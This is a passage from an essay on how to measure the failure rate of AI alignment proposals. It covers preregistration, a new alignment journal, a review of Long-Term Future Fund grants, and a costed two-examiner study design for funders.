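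Those results are weaker evidence about human ability than the headline comparison suggests. The verdict on power seeking depends on one person's idea. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from well over a hundred earlier results. The 30 ideas therefore measure how often a plausible first draft works, but most published methods have been revised.

The log covers only faults that researchers can already measure. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In one early trial, agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and their best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The trial shows that keeping such a log can work on a leading model, but the audit still depended on an AI judge that could recognise bad behaviour. Nobody can run the same test on a scheme for supervising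 systems that understand more than any available judge. Chen and colleagues also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so the agents have no score to improve.

### Preregistration, a new journal and old grants

Human researchers could freeze their plans as the agents did. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, proposes that they register their plans in advance and submit the results to a venue that has promised to publish them. Such a database would save people from repeating one another's failures and give outsiders a list of attempts to sample from.

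The same post lists serious objections. A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a technique if the researchers were incompetent, so somebody has to check the quality of the work, and the people qualified to do that have better uses for their time. Companies would leave out private research. Dangerous work is a problem whether or not it is included, because including it spreads it and omitting it leaves a visible gap that a newcomer might fill. The author concludes that the database is probably not a good idea, given its cost and chances of success, and suggests that senior researchers speak up for negative results or that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

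Small grants for writing up failures would produce more reports of them. But without a list of attempts, nobody would know how many failures were still missing, and the grants would also bias the sample, since researchers would write up the failures that were easiest to explain. Funding a list of attempts may be a better use of the money. Even a register of plans that didn't require anyone to publish would let outsiders count the attempts that never led to a report.

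The Alignment Journal, a new venue, began by inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors want more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work and formalisation attempts that failed for a clear reason. However, they will normally reject, without review, papers on training techniques that lack a principled basis and are supported mainly by performance. They also decline attack and defence papers that don't engage with theory.

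This policy makes sense for a journal about foundations, but a team whose training technique had no effect will still have nowhere obvious to send the result. If the journal succeeds, the record may become more complete about theoretical failures while null results on training techniques remain unpublished.

The journal's reviewing process could help more. The editors plan to list manuscripts under review on the journal's home page, so outsiders could follow what happens to each one. They also plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and to print a reviewer's assessment beside every accepted paper. That would give some proposals closer scrutiny than they now get. But the assessment appears only if the paper does, and authors who can't agree with the reviewers on its wording may withdraw the paper, so the harshest assessments could go unpublished.

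Funders already have lists of attempts. Psychological treatments don't need a drug regulator's approval, so *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* started with depression trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on long-term risks, published its grant recipients and some of its reasons for funding them. Its April 2019 list has 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total.

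*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews 23 grants from that round and the one before it, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Nuño Sempere rated the grants by searching for public traces of each. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, three had been less successful than hoped, and three had not succeeded. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

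The share of grants that met expectations is 48% if all of those six failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure. But when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to assess, so a quick search of the public record would have misjudged them.

His review is only a rough precedent for a study of alignment proposals. The grants paid for many kinds of work, including educational videos and a community centre in Moscow. He rated them against expectations, so a modest project could score better than an ambitious one that achieved more. He also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

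He kept all but two of the individual verdicts private because he worried that a bad review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that some of his judgements might be wrong. Any follow-up study that publishes its verdicts will make people less willing to take part, but outsiders can't check verdicts that are kept private.

Grant lists also start too late. Sempere noticed that people did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. He suggests that they may first pursue an idea without pay and get a grant only after showing that they can do it. If so, the early failures happen before any grant, and the list contains mostly people whose first attempts went well.

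### A study that a funder could run

Suppose a funder supports 100 alignment projects over two years and requires each team to log every method it seriously tries. For each method, the team writes a page on how it should work and what result would count as failure, and an independent system records the date. A new idea counts as a new attempt, while a change of settings or a repair goes under the original entry. Teams may keep their entries secret for two years, but they can't delete them.

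If each team logs three methods, the sampling frame contains 300 attempts. Someone who doesn't know the results groups the attempts by the idea they depend on, so that the study can report how many separate ideas broke as well as how many attempts did. The funder then draws 50 attempts at random from all 300, including any that a team abandoned after a week.

Two paid examiners work on each of the 50, independently and for the same number of hours. For a training technique, they rerun the experiment, compare the technique with a simple alternative, and use at least one test the team hasn't seen. For a theoretical scheme, they look for a counterexample and state the scheme's assumptions about the world. They must also report the attacks that failed. The team may then repair the method once, and the examiners review the repaired version.

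Using two examiners makes it possible to estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose one finds flaws in 24 of the 50 attempts, the other in 20, and they agree on 16. Together they have found 28 flawed attempts. If they work independently, the second examiner should catch the same share of all flawed attempts as of those the first one caught, which is 16/24. The estimated total is therefore

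24 × 20 / 16 = 30

so about two flawed attempts escaped both of them. If the examiners think alike, they will overlook the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. The funder could test for this by adding a few proposals with faults that it already knows about.

Examiners' time would be the largest expense. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, and an AI agent cost them about $4 an hour. The budget below uses those rates, but the hours and the coordinator's cost are assumptions.

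| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Logging 300 attempts, 2 hours each | $90,000 |
| Two examiners for 50 attempts, 40 hours each | $600,000 |
| Two examiners for 25 repaired versions, 20 hours each | $150,000 |
| AI agents examining all 300 attempts, 40 hours each | $48,000 |
| A coordinator for two years | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,188,000 |

Computing for experiments on large models would cost extra. The AI examiners are cheap enough to use on the whole list, and comparing their findings with people's on 50 of the attempts would show how far to trust the AI's. The Alignment Journal's editors estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000. If each project costs about as much as one paper, the study would add between 6% and 24% to the funder's spending.

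A smaller version could cost $150,000. It would keep the log and pay for ordinary reviews of 20 randomly chosen attempts, at the journal's expected price of about $3,000 per paper. If 60% of them broke, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 39% to 81%. With 50 attempts and the same percentage broken, it would run from 46% to 74%. Both intervals would be wider if many of the attempts shared an idea.

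Before paying for the study, the funder should ask optimists and pessimists what share of attempts they would expect to break if alignment were hard, and what share if it were easy. If they answer 80% and 40%, the study could be quite informative. If they answer 95% and 90%, even 48 breaks in 50 independent attempts would favour "hard" by only about 3 to 1, and the funder might do better to study why proposals fail.

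Several biases would remain. The funder's taste in whom to support would shape the list. It could reduce this bias by asking all applicants, including those it turns down, to list what they have tried and let examiners look at a few of those ideas. AI companies do much of the work on current training methods and would have little reason to open their logs. Researchers who know that somebody will count their failures may stop writing down their wilder ideas, or try fewer of them.

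Spending equal hours on each proposal doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny. Examiners can run a training technique and see what happens, but they can't test a scheme for superhuman systems on such systems. The scheme might survive the study only because neither examiner thought of the right counterexample in 40 hours.
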